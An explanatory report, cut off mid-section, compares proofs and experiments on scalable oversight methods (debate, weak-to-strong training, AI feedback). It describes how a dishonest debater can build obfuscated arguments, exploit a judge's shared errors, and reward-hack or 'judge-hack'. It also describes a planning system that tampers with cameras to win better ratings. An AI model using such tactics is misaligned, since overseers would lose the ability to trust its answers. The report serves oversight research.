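# Formal theory and empirical iteration in AI oversight research: which better predicts whether a method will scale

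## Scalable oversight and what it means to predict that a method will scale

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues raised it in 2016, when they asked how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight during training, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...". This is harder than the problem of a supervisor who is short of time, because more time might not help.

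*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a language model that drafts very long legal contracts, because small mistakes in contracts are expensive. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. Training the model requires many labels that mark drafts as good or bad, and a lawyer who reads a whole contract closely produces only one. If the lawyer skims instead, the model learns to write contracts that look good when skimmed, even if they contain mistakes.

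Most training of this kind uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, illustrated the problem with a graph of two lines. As AI improves, the tasks it can attempt get harder, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Leike expected human feedback to start failing where the lines cross, and gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base full of subtle bugs.

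Researchers have proposed several remedies. Any claim that one of them will keep working on systems much stronger than today's is a forecast. The evidence for it comes from proofs about a mathematical model of the method and from measurements of the method in use on current systems. The same companies, and often the same people, have produced both.

### Three methods

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the sole winner the one that said the most useful true thing. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks.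 The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without surveying every destination. The method depends on the paper's claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving et al. add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), also at OpenAI, proposed weak-to-strong training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a superhuman system. To show how well the large model could have done, they trained an equally large comparison model on correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap between the small model and the comparison model that the weakly supervised model closes.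 The hope is that a strong model can already do the task, so weak labels only need to elicit that ability. Burns and colleagues reserve the term "scalable oversight" for methods that improve the supervision itself, and contrast these with their own attempt to generalise beyond the supervision. Both approaches address the same problem, and the wider definition covers both.

AI feedback replaces human ratings with a model's judgements. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a version of this method based on roughly ten principles written in plain English. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. A model then used the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and its choices supplied the reward for a further round of training. Training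 on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. The researchers used none for harmlessness, although they kept human labels for helpfulness.

Some of the same organizations and researchers have worked on both theory and experiment. The debate proposal, which introduced the complexity theory, came from OpenAI and included a small experiment on images of digits. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the theory further in 2023, and the sequel to that work, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), includes work done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Geoffrey Irving has worked at all three, and in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that relies heavily on theory. Amodei co-wrote both the debate paper and the constitutional AI paper. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner helped write OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and then a follow-up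 from Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that most of the Google DeepMind oversight team's effort goes into empirical work on debate, which the team has not yet published.

### Two styles of research, and research taste

What separates the styles is what a researcher does next when a method fails.

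In the formal style, a researcher who finds a failure goes back to the definitions. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, described a prose version of this routine in *My research methodology* in 2021. The researcher thinks of an algorithm, then of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, whether or not the story has ever happened. Christiano imagines, for instance, a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, with people rating the predicted footage. A plan that secretly tampers with the cameras could produce footage that people rate above any real future. Christiano considers this possibility enough to conclude that human feedback cannot handle the worst case. The researcher then redesigns the algorithm, looks for a contradiction in the story, or adds an explicit assumption about the world that rules the story out. Debate theorists do the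 same with more mathematics. They model the judge as a computer with limited resources and prove that the honest side can win. When somebody finds a case that breaks the result, they change the rules of the debate or add a condition to the theorem, and prove it again.

In the empirical style, researchers test a method, and if it scores poorly, they change it and test it again. Leike's stated interest was in building prototypes and seeing how well they work. Scoring them is difficult because the tasks of interest are the ones nobody can mark. To get around this, Leike suggested planting a subtle flaw in a real answer and testing whether people find it more often with an AI assistant than without one. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks that specialists could do but ordinary participants and current models could not, so that specialists could mark the answers. In their trial, people who chatted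 with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.

Formal theory and empirical iteration are ways of working rather than opposing groups of researchers. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that empirical work is all that matters. Irving, who is known partly for theoretical work, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the most persistent known flaw in debate first appeared in experiments with human debaters.

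The choice of style reflects what researchers call taste, meaning judgement about which problems and results are worth pursuing. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. He says it is slow to learn because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. He also notes that neighbouring research "schools" can have quite different tastes. Taste is hard to acquire quickly in oversight research because the most important test is whether a method works on systems beyond human ability across most tasks, and nobody has had such a system to practise on.

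Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much to rely on theory. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso compares theory that comes before validating experiments to a cart before the horse, and regrets the years he spent on mathematically attractive methods that never proved useful. Resolution's founding post holds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". The two positions are closer than these statements suggest. Garriga-Alonso's main examples, such as Bayesian deep learning, are techniques for making models work better, and anyone can run a benchmark to see whether the mathematics helped. Superhuman systems have no such decisive benchmark, so the comparison is weaker there, though his warning about elegant but useless theories still applies. Resolution concedes that its proofs will concern toy settings and that an experiment could always add confidence.

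### Three senses of "scale"

A claim that a method "scales" can refer to three different kinds of growth.

One is a wider capability gap, where the supervised system is further ahead of its supervisor. Weak-to-strong experiments vary the gap directly by pairing supervisors and students of different sizes. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured it in four games, including debate, using Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the best success rate at a fixed gap, but every protocol did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

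A method may also need to scale to longer or more complex tasks. The contract is an example, because the lawyer could check any single clause but there are so many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements a debate needs stays constant however long the underlying work becomes. The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could have checked, given enough time. The result does not cover a system that reaches good answers by hunches it cannot spell out, however short the task.

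The third is stronger training pressure, meaning more optimisation of the system against the judge's verdicts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving illustrates this with the board game Go. A program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only on that opponent, and it loses badly to a strong player. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the rewarded measure without doing what it was meant to measure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the narrower term "judge hacking" for cases where a system learns to exploit the biases of the person or model that decides debates. A judge that is accurate at the start of training may be useless by the end, even if neither the judge nor the tasks have changed.

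A method can scale in one of these senses and fail in another. If the human in a debate has to check only one step of a long contract, debate has solved the problem of length. But the proof describes what happens when the honest side plays well, and training has to produce a player that does. Resolution's founders use debate as an example when they argue that safe equilibria are of no use if practical training never reaches them. The trial by Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get good answers from an unreliable assistant, but nobody trained the assistant against those people's verdicts, so the result doesn't show whether the method would hold up under training pressure.

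Sometimes several things change at once when a method is scaled up, which makes it hard to tell why it failed. Wen and colleagues had AI agents invent weak-to-strong methods for small models, and one of the agents' better ideas closed 0.78 of the performance gap. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. The method did not scale, but the data and training set-up had changed along with the model's size, and any of these could have been the cause. Wen and colleagues suspect the way they extracted the model's preferences rather than a fundamental limit.

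### What counts as a prediction

A prediction about whether a method will scale counts if someone made it before the result, if it specifies the conditions under which the method works or fails, and if it could have been wrong. This test is strict because, after a method fails, it is easy to find a theorem or a graph that seems to have predicted the failure.

The central claim of debate meets part of this test. Irving and his co-authors committed to it in 2018, long before anyone could run a serious debate between language models, and experiments could plainly contradict it. But they did not say in which settings lying would be harder than refuting. Leike's crossing lines have a similar weakness. Leike says the lines cross when tasks become too hard for humans to evaluate, but not which tasks those are or when this will happen.

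Bai and colleagues make a more specific prediction and a much vaguer one. They measured how well models of increasing size could pick the better of two answers on 438 test questions, and from the trend they expected models larger than 52 billion parameters to rival preference models trained on human labels. Because this prediction includes a model size and a standard of comparison, the next generation of models could have refuted it. Its scope is modest, since people had written the questions and knew the better answers. On supervising very powerful systems, they say only that the approach may work if the supervisor's ability keeps pace with the system's and the supervisor stays aligned with human intentions. These conditions are so close to a description of success that it is hard to picture a result that would count against the prediction.

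An experiment cannot refute a correct proof, so a proof alone is not a forecast. It becomes one when someone claims that real debaters and real judges come close enough to its assumptions, and that claim is what should be scored. A proof states its conditions in full, which experimenters have to work harder to do. They also face a temptation, which theorists mostly avoid, to adjust a method until it passes the one test at hand. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times while improving them, but guarded against this by keeping their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Success on the held-out half confirms a small prediction, but only about systems and tasks much like those already studied.

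Results from real use would settle more than experiments can, but they are scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Irving believes, without claiming inside knowledge, that the companies have for some time trained models against AI critiques of the models' work. If that counts as production use of an oversight protocol, AI feedback is the only one of the three methods with a record outside the laboratory, and forecasts about debate and weak-to-strong training have so far been tested only in experiments.

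## Proofs that a weak judge can check a debate

The proofs about debate come from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Complexity theorists have long studied a situation that resembles oversight, in which a weak but trustworthy machine (the verifier) queries a powerful machine (the prover) whose answers may be false. In debate, the judge is the verifier and the two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob, are the provers.

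### The 2018 theorem

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. They then asked which questions a debate would settle correctly if both sides played perfectly.

The problems a weak judge can settle depend on how many turns the debaters get. Without a debate, the judge can settle only the problems it can work out alone, a class called P. If one system, Alice, may offer the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If a second system, Bob, may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further turn adds another layer of claim and response. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with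 the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating game of this form.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A program that reuses its memory can run for an extremely long time, so some of these problems are far beyond any real machine. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

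Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the range is all numbers below 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Alice states the total number of primes and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the false part, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test that number for primality. If the original total was false, Alice's claim about the last number is also false, and the test exposes it.

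But Bob has to count the primes to know which half contains the error. For numbers of 1,000 bits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2^500 steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters can do this. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, this assumption allows debates that an honest system can win only by searching through every possible solution. No real system could do that, and the theorem doesn't establish who wins when the honest side runs out of time. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only".

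### Human judgement as a black box

The 2018 theorem also treats the judge as a program, but nobody has a program that captures a lawyer's sense of whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions in a single step. Other machines can query the oracle but cannot look inside it. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

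This choice rules out some of the best-known theorems about weak verifiers. Adi Shamir's 1992 result, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim by answering its questions, but has little chance of convincing it of a false one. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can encode the solution to an NP problem so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits of the encoding has a real chance of catching a mistake. If these results applied to human judgement, oversight might need only one AI system, with no opponent.

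The interactive-proof results do not apply to human judgement, because their proofs use the inner workings of the computation. The proof of IP = PSPACE rewrites a program as algebra, so that a lie in one place changes the values almost everywhere and a few random tests expose it. No one can rewrite a lawyer's judgement in this way. A result "relativizes" if it still holds when every machine involved has access to the same black box, called an oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chor, Goldreich and Hastad, 1990) showed that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, so IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and that the failure extends to proof systems with several provers on the same side. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* examined why the interactive-proof results behave this way, after they had led many theorists to reconsider how much relativization matters.

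Chor and his co-authors proved the stronger result that a prover cannot always establish even that no counterexample exists. Suppose exactly one of a contract's 10,000 clauses is unfair, and the verifier can identify it only by querying the black box. If a lone prover asserts that every clause is fair, the verifier can do little except test clauses, and testing 100 at random would find the unfair one only 1% of the time. Debate therefore adds an opponent who, if they know which clause is unfair, can point to it so that the verifier can confirm it with one query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that efficient checking is still possible with a black box if the provers compete, although *How to Avoid Debate* has since returned to a single prover.

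### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a kind of debate that limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Their definition keeps track of three costs, which are the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle. It also sets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
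- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of convincing the judge to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. If nothing in the debate is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. A debate is "doubly efficient" when the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The judge's time may grow at most linearly with the length of the problem and of a single oracle question. The number of oracle questions must grow more slowly than the problem's length, and ideally stays constant.

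The time limit applies only to the honest debater. A dishonest debater may use unlimited computation and must still lose, which turns the informal claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie into a statement that can be proved mathematically.

When a debater consults the oracle, the answer represents the model's own prediction of what a person would say, and takes no human time. When the judge consults it, an actual person answers, so the number of judge queries is the number of human judgements that a developer must pay for in each training debate. After training, the models still debate, but no person takes part, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

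The first result, Theorem 5.1, applies to any problem that a program can solve in T steps with S units of memory while consulting human judgement. Any such problem has a debate in which the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, the judge needs O(S log T) time, and the judge asks O(1) questions. The O leaves out a fixed multiplier, so O(1) means a number that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The debate works by halving, like the one about primes. Alice describes the complete state of the program's memory at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this until one step is left. The judge has to read about log T descriptions of the memory, each of size S, which is a lot if the memory holds an entire contract.

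Cross-examination removes most of that reading. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, introduced the idea in their report on work at OpenAI in 2019. The participants may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate, so a liar has to tell the same lie every time. With language models this is easy to arrange, since one can run the same model again with the earlier messages removed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the judge read only selected parts of the debate. Their Theorem 5.3 then lowers the judge's time to O(l log T), where l is the length of one oracle question, and leaves the other two costs as they were. The debate has three steps:

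1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including a predicted human answer wherever the program calls for judgement.
2. Bob names one step that Alice supposedly got wrong, and the earlier lines on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step, asking a person if it requires judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

The proof is short. If Alice's answer is right, she can write down the true record, and every step in it will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step in her record doesn't follow from the lines before it, because a record with no bad steps would have ended in the right answer. Bob can find a bad step by running the program.

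Theorem 7.1 extends this to cases where nobody has told the models how to solve the problem. Alice proposes a solution with an argument for it, and the debate is about whether the argument passes a careful check. The time limits start once Alice has the solution, so the theorem covers the time needed to defend a good solution but not the time needed to find one.

### A contract check with 10,000 steps

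Suppose a law firm's instructions for checking a contract take 10,000 steps to follow. Some steps are mechanical, such as finding where the contract defines a term, but most require a lawyer's opinion. At five minutes a step, a full check takes 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

In the debate, Alice claims that the contract is sound and writes out all 10,000 steps of her check. At step 6,214, she predicts that a lawyer would read the termination clause as binding on both parties. Bob has run the same check and disagrees, so he points to step 6,214 and the definition it relies on. A lawyer reads the clause and the definition and answers one question, which takes five minutes. For a contract ten times as long, the debaters would do slightly more than ten times the work, and the lawyer would still answer one question.

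Bob has to name the step where Alice makes the error. If Alice misreads the termination clause but reasons correctly from there on, step 9,000 may be false and still follow from what she has written. If Bob named step 9,000, the judge would approve it and Alice would win.

Only the judge does less work. Alice must write out every step in a form that a person could check, and Bob must go through all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, considers how long this record might be. Human thought and machine reasoning are both computations, so on a standard assumption about computing, the human-checkable version of an argument should be at most polynomially longer than the machine's own. That can still be impractically long. If the length squares, 10,000 machine steps become 100 million human ones. A model may also have learned a shortcut during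 training whose full justification is about as long as the training data. Expanding only the disputed part of a short argument would reduce the length, but it allows obfuscated arguments, the problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses.

The proof also assumes that an honest debater knows exactly what people would say. Suppose every step needs a lawyer's opinion and Alice predicts those opinions correctly 99.9% of the time. Then an honest record of 10,000 steps contains about ten errors, and Bob can win by pointing to any of them, even though the contract is sound. For Alice to have a 90% chance of a clean record, her error rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Longer tasks therefore require more accurate debaters, even though they don't require more human effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate the debaters' power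 here, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

A further assumption is that a person can judge one step in isolation. Irving and colleagues tested readers' intuitions about this with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether a certain "free functor" is unique, given three statements about functors that they both accept. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. The example works because mathematical inference follows explicit rules. But a lawyer's reading of a clause often depends on the purpose of the whole deal, in which case the "relevant lines" Bob has to supply might be most of the contract.

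### When people disagree

Lawyers disagree about clauses, so an oracle that always gives the same answer is a poor model of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Consulting the oracle then represents asking a randomly chosen person a yes-or-no question, which has some probability of getting a yes.

Randomness gives a dishonest debater a new opportunity, which Irving and colleagues had noticed in 2018. If every step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the chance outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is wildly improbable. They could not find a natural debate that prevented this. The 2023 solution is to have the debaters draw the outcomes together:

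1. At each step Alice states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random then so is the result, and neither debater can steer it.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the debaters record a yes, and otherwise a no.
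4. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's figure.

If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

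Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if no oracle probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of a final yes changes by less than K times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a survey, where a few wrong answers barely change the share of people who said yes, but a single wrong answer changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so K is very large for the odd-or-even question. They argue that there is little point in computing something so fragile from data that always contain some error.

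That is reasonable for surveys, but the contract example has a similar fragility. The check is meant to detect whether any clause contains a fatal mistake. Suppose the chance that a lawyer reports a fatal mistake rises from 0 to 1 in 10,000 at each of 10,000 steps. The chance that the check reports at least one mistake then rises from 0 to about 63%, so K is roughly as large as the number of steps. The law firm could make its instructions less fragile by taking the majority opinion of several lawyers on every clause, as long as lawyers are not evenly split, but Alice would then have more to write out.

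K matters because it determines how much work the debate requires. Theorem 6.2 gives the honest debater O(K²T log T) time and the judge O(K² + l log T) time, with O(K²) human judgements. The honest side wins with probability at least three fifths, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring that probability as close to one as desired. Only the small log T term in the judge's work grows with the length of the task. But the constant hidden by the O is very large. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million human judgements of the one disputed step to test whether Alice's probability is within a six-hundredth of the truth.

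Asking one person about every step of the 10,000-step contract would take at most 10,000 judgements, so the debate needs about 2,000 times as many as the check it replaces. With these constants, it saves human effort only when the computation exceeds about 20 million steps. A sharper analysis could probably lower that number. The K² factor would be harder to remove, since estimating a probability ten times more precisely generally takes a hundred times as many samples. The protocol saves human judgements only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. A contract check does not meet this condition if one stray answer can overturn it.

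The mathematics is secure because Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised Theorem 6.2 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to the code's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the formal version proves that the debate gives correct results, counts only oracle queries as time, and assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The paper's constants differ from the formal ones, and in the paper Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the formal ones. When Irving (2023) announced the code to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, he called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

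### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a different quantity, the number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest possible number a problem's debate query complexity. It counts the bits the judge reads from the question and from what the debaters wrote, but not any text the judge leaves unread.

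Their basic bound concerns circuits, which are computations built from simple gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates can solve a problem, the judge needs to read at most log2(s) + 3 bits. The debate is again a cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log2(s) bits to identify one of s gates, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, Alice writes down about a trillion bits and the judge reads 43.

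The main theorem covers much harder problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a modest hint added, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. An ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge who gets the same kind of hint can decide the same class, so limiting the judge to O(log n) bits does not reduce what debate can decide.

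The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out every gate of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict. Bob points to a faulty gate, and the judge checks only that gate. In the other direction, a judge who reads only a few bits can reach only a limited number of places in the debate, so the debaters can leave out most of what they would have written.

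They also show that the judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log2(n) bits, and allowing the judge to choose at random saves no more than about three. For a million-bit question, this minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read roughly 20 bits however complex the problem is, but that is the most favourable case. Their formula allows up to 43 if the judge's computation has as many gates as the square of the question's length. Both numbers are so small that the difference hardly matters in practice.

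More importantly, this paper returns to all-powerful debaters. It also has no oracle for human judgement, so its 43 bits are bits of text that a program looks up rather than human opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both points as open problems, along with whether debates between actual language models show the same pattern. The 2026 theorem is therefore weaker evidence about oversight than the 2023 theorems, even though it covers more problems. It does rule out one worry, that some debates might be impossible to judge without reading most of them.

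### What the theorems predict about scaling

The clearest forecast from these proofs is that, if their assumptions hold, longer tasks should not need more human judgement per debate. Experimenters could test this by lengthening a task while keeping each step equally hard. The forecast would be wrong if judges who saw only the disputed step became less accurate as the record grew.

The theorems also imply that a wider capability gap between the debaters and the judge should do no harm by itself, because a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power still loses. If judges do get worse as debaters get stronger, one of the assumptions must have failed. The honest debater may have been unable to write out the argument or to predict what people would say, or people may have got the disputed step wrong. An experiment that only showed falling accuracy would not identify these possible causes.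 But the theorems do not estimate how strong a system can become before one of these failures occurs. Irving and colleagues inferred from theirs that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

The theorems predict almost nothing about training pressure, since training still has to find the winning honest strategy and keep it. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that would prevent this, in which both debaters learn to be honest and gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so whichever one starts lying again wins. They knew of no theory that explained why self-play training should settle on optimal play. Real debaters will be imperfect, and Irving and colleagues described the hope that strong but imperfect debaters would still try to be honest as "far from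 a solid argument". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), rests its argument for safety on both a sound debate protocol and separate "exploration guarantees" about the training process.

The same sketch calls for good human input. The random oracle accounts for disagreement among people, but not for errors that most of them share. Suppose 90% of lawyers would miss a trap in a certain clause. The oracle would then answer "no trap" with 90% probability, an honest Alice would have to report 90%, and the debate would reproduce the lawyers' mistake. Asking more lawyers would only give a more precise estimate of that 90%. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible causes of such systematic error.

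Debate may even make rare errors of this kind more damaging. If people reliably misjudge one of the 10,000 steps in the contract check, a supervisor who spot-checks a random step will land on it one time in 10,000. In a debate, the judge can check a single step because Bob chooses which one, and a dishonest Bob who knows about the weakness will choose that step every time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions, either chosen at random or chosen to do the most harm. UK AISI suggests assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and redesigning the debate so that the system reports uncertainty when those errors could change the answer. This still requires an assumption about how often people are wrong, but a weaker one than assuming they never are.

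## Obfuscated arguments: a failure found by experiment and a proof written to meet it

The 2018 theorem assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a kind of false argument whose flaw neither debater could find, and they had no rule that would stop it. Five years later, theorists designed a new form of debate to address this and published a theorem about it, but the theorem turned out to contain an error.

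### Debates about physics

In each debate, one person defended the correct answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one, on topics such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. A judge who did not know the answer chose the winner. The team first recruited judges online, but many were inattentive, so it added a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the debate problems hard.

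The team found several ways for a dishonest debater to win or stall, and changed the rules to stop each one:

| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Give vague answers and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the next round covers one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that together give a false impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
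| Reinterpret an ambiguous statement later on | The opponent can question a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate |
| Return to the same question again and again | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Claim 99.99% confidence when 98% is right | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are |

The last change was necessary because, if the judge picked the better answer, the overconfident debater would win 98% of the time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the team quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until it got stuck on this one.

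An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many hard parts that neither debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false, but she doesn't need to know which. She then splits each of them in the same way, using new statements that are also about 50% likely to be true. Each round of splitting doubles the number of statements, and exactly one is still false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find that it is true.

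In a physics debate, the dishonest debater picks intermediate claims that an honest expert could plausibly make. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. They published worked examples rather than win rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their evidence therefore shows that people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments would win.

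Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. In one pair of honest examples, each argument had about 30 statements even with less than half of the reasoning written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to side with the honest debater. With either kind of argument, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it contains a mistake but cannot point to it.

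### Why a challenger cannot find the flaw

Prime numbers provide a clear example. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the range up to its square root into 100 intervals, and say that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the 100 subclaims is false, but neither knows which.

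In recursive debate, where the debaters keep breaking a disputed claim into smaller ones, the challenger must pick one subclaim to dispute. If all 100 are equally suspect, he picks the false one 1% of the time and otherwise loses. If the liar can then hide the flaw among another 100 parts, the challenger's chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They saw no similarly easy way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones in the physics debates.

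Irving's claim that experiments found the problem first is only partly right. According to Barnes and Christiano, Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments showed that dishonest people could often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language, while appearing to play honestly, and theorists had not known how easily this could be done.

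Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify enormous arguments by examining small parts of them. They now expected it to work only if the argument was small relative to the computation used in training, or robust enough to fail only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert cannot write out a justification that a layperson could check. Irving expects the same problem to threaten other methods, including AI feedback, once they supervise systems beyond human ability.

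Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem, but only because Alice writes out her whole argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. Alice is called the prover and Bob the estimator. In the version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

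1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small payment if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
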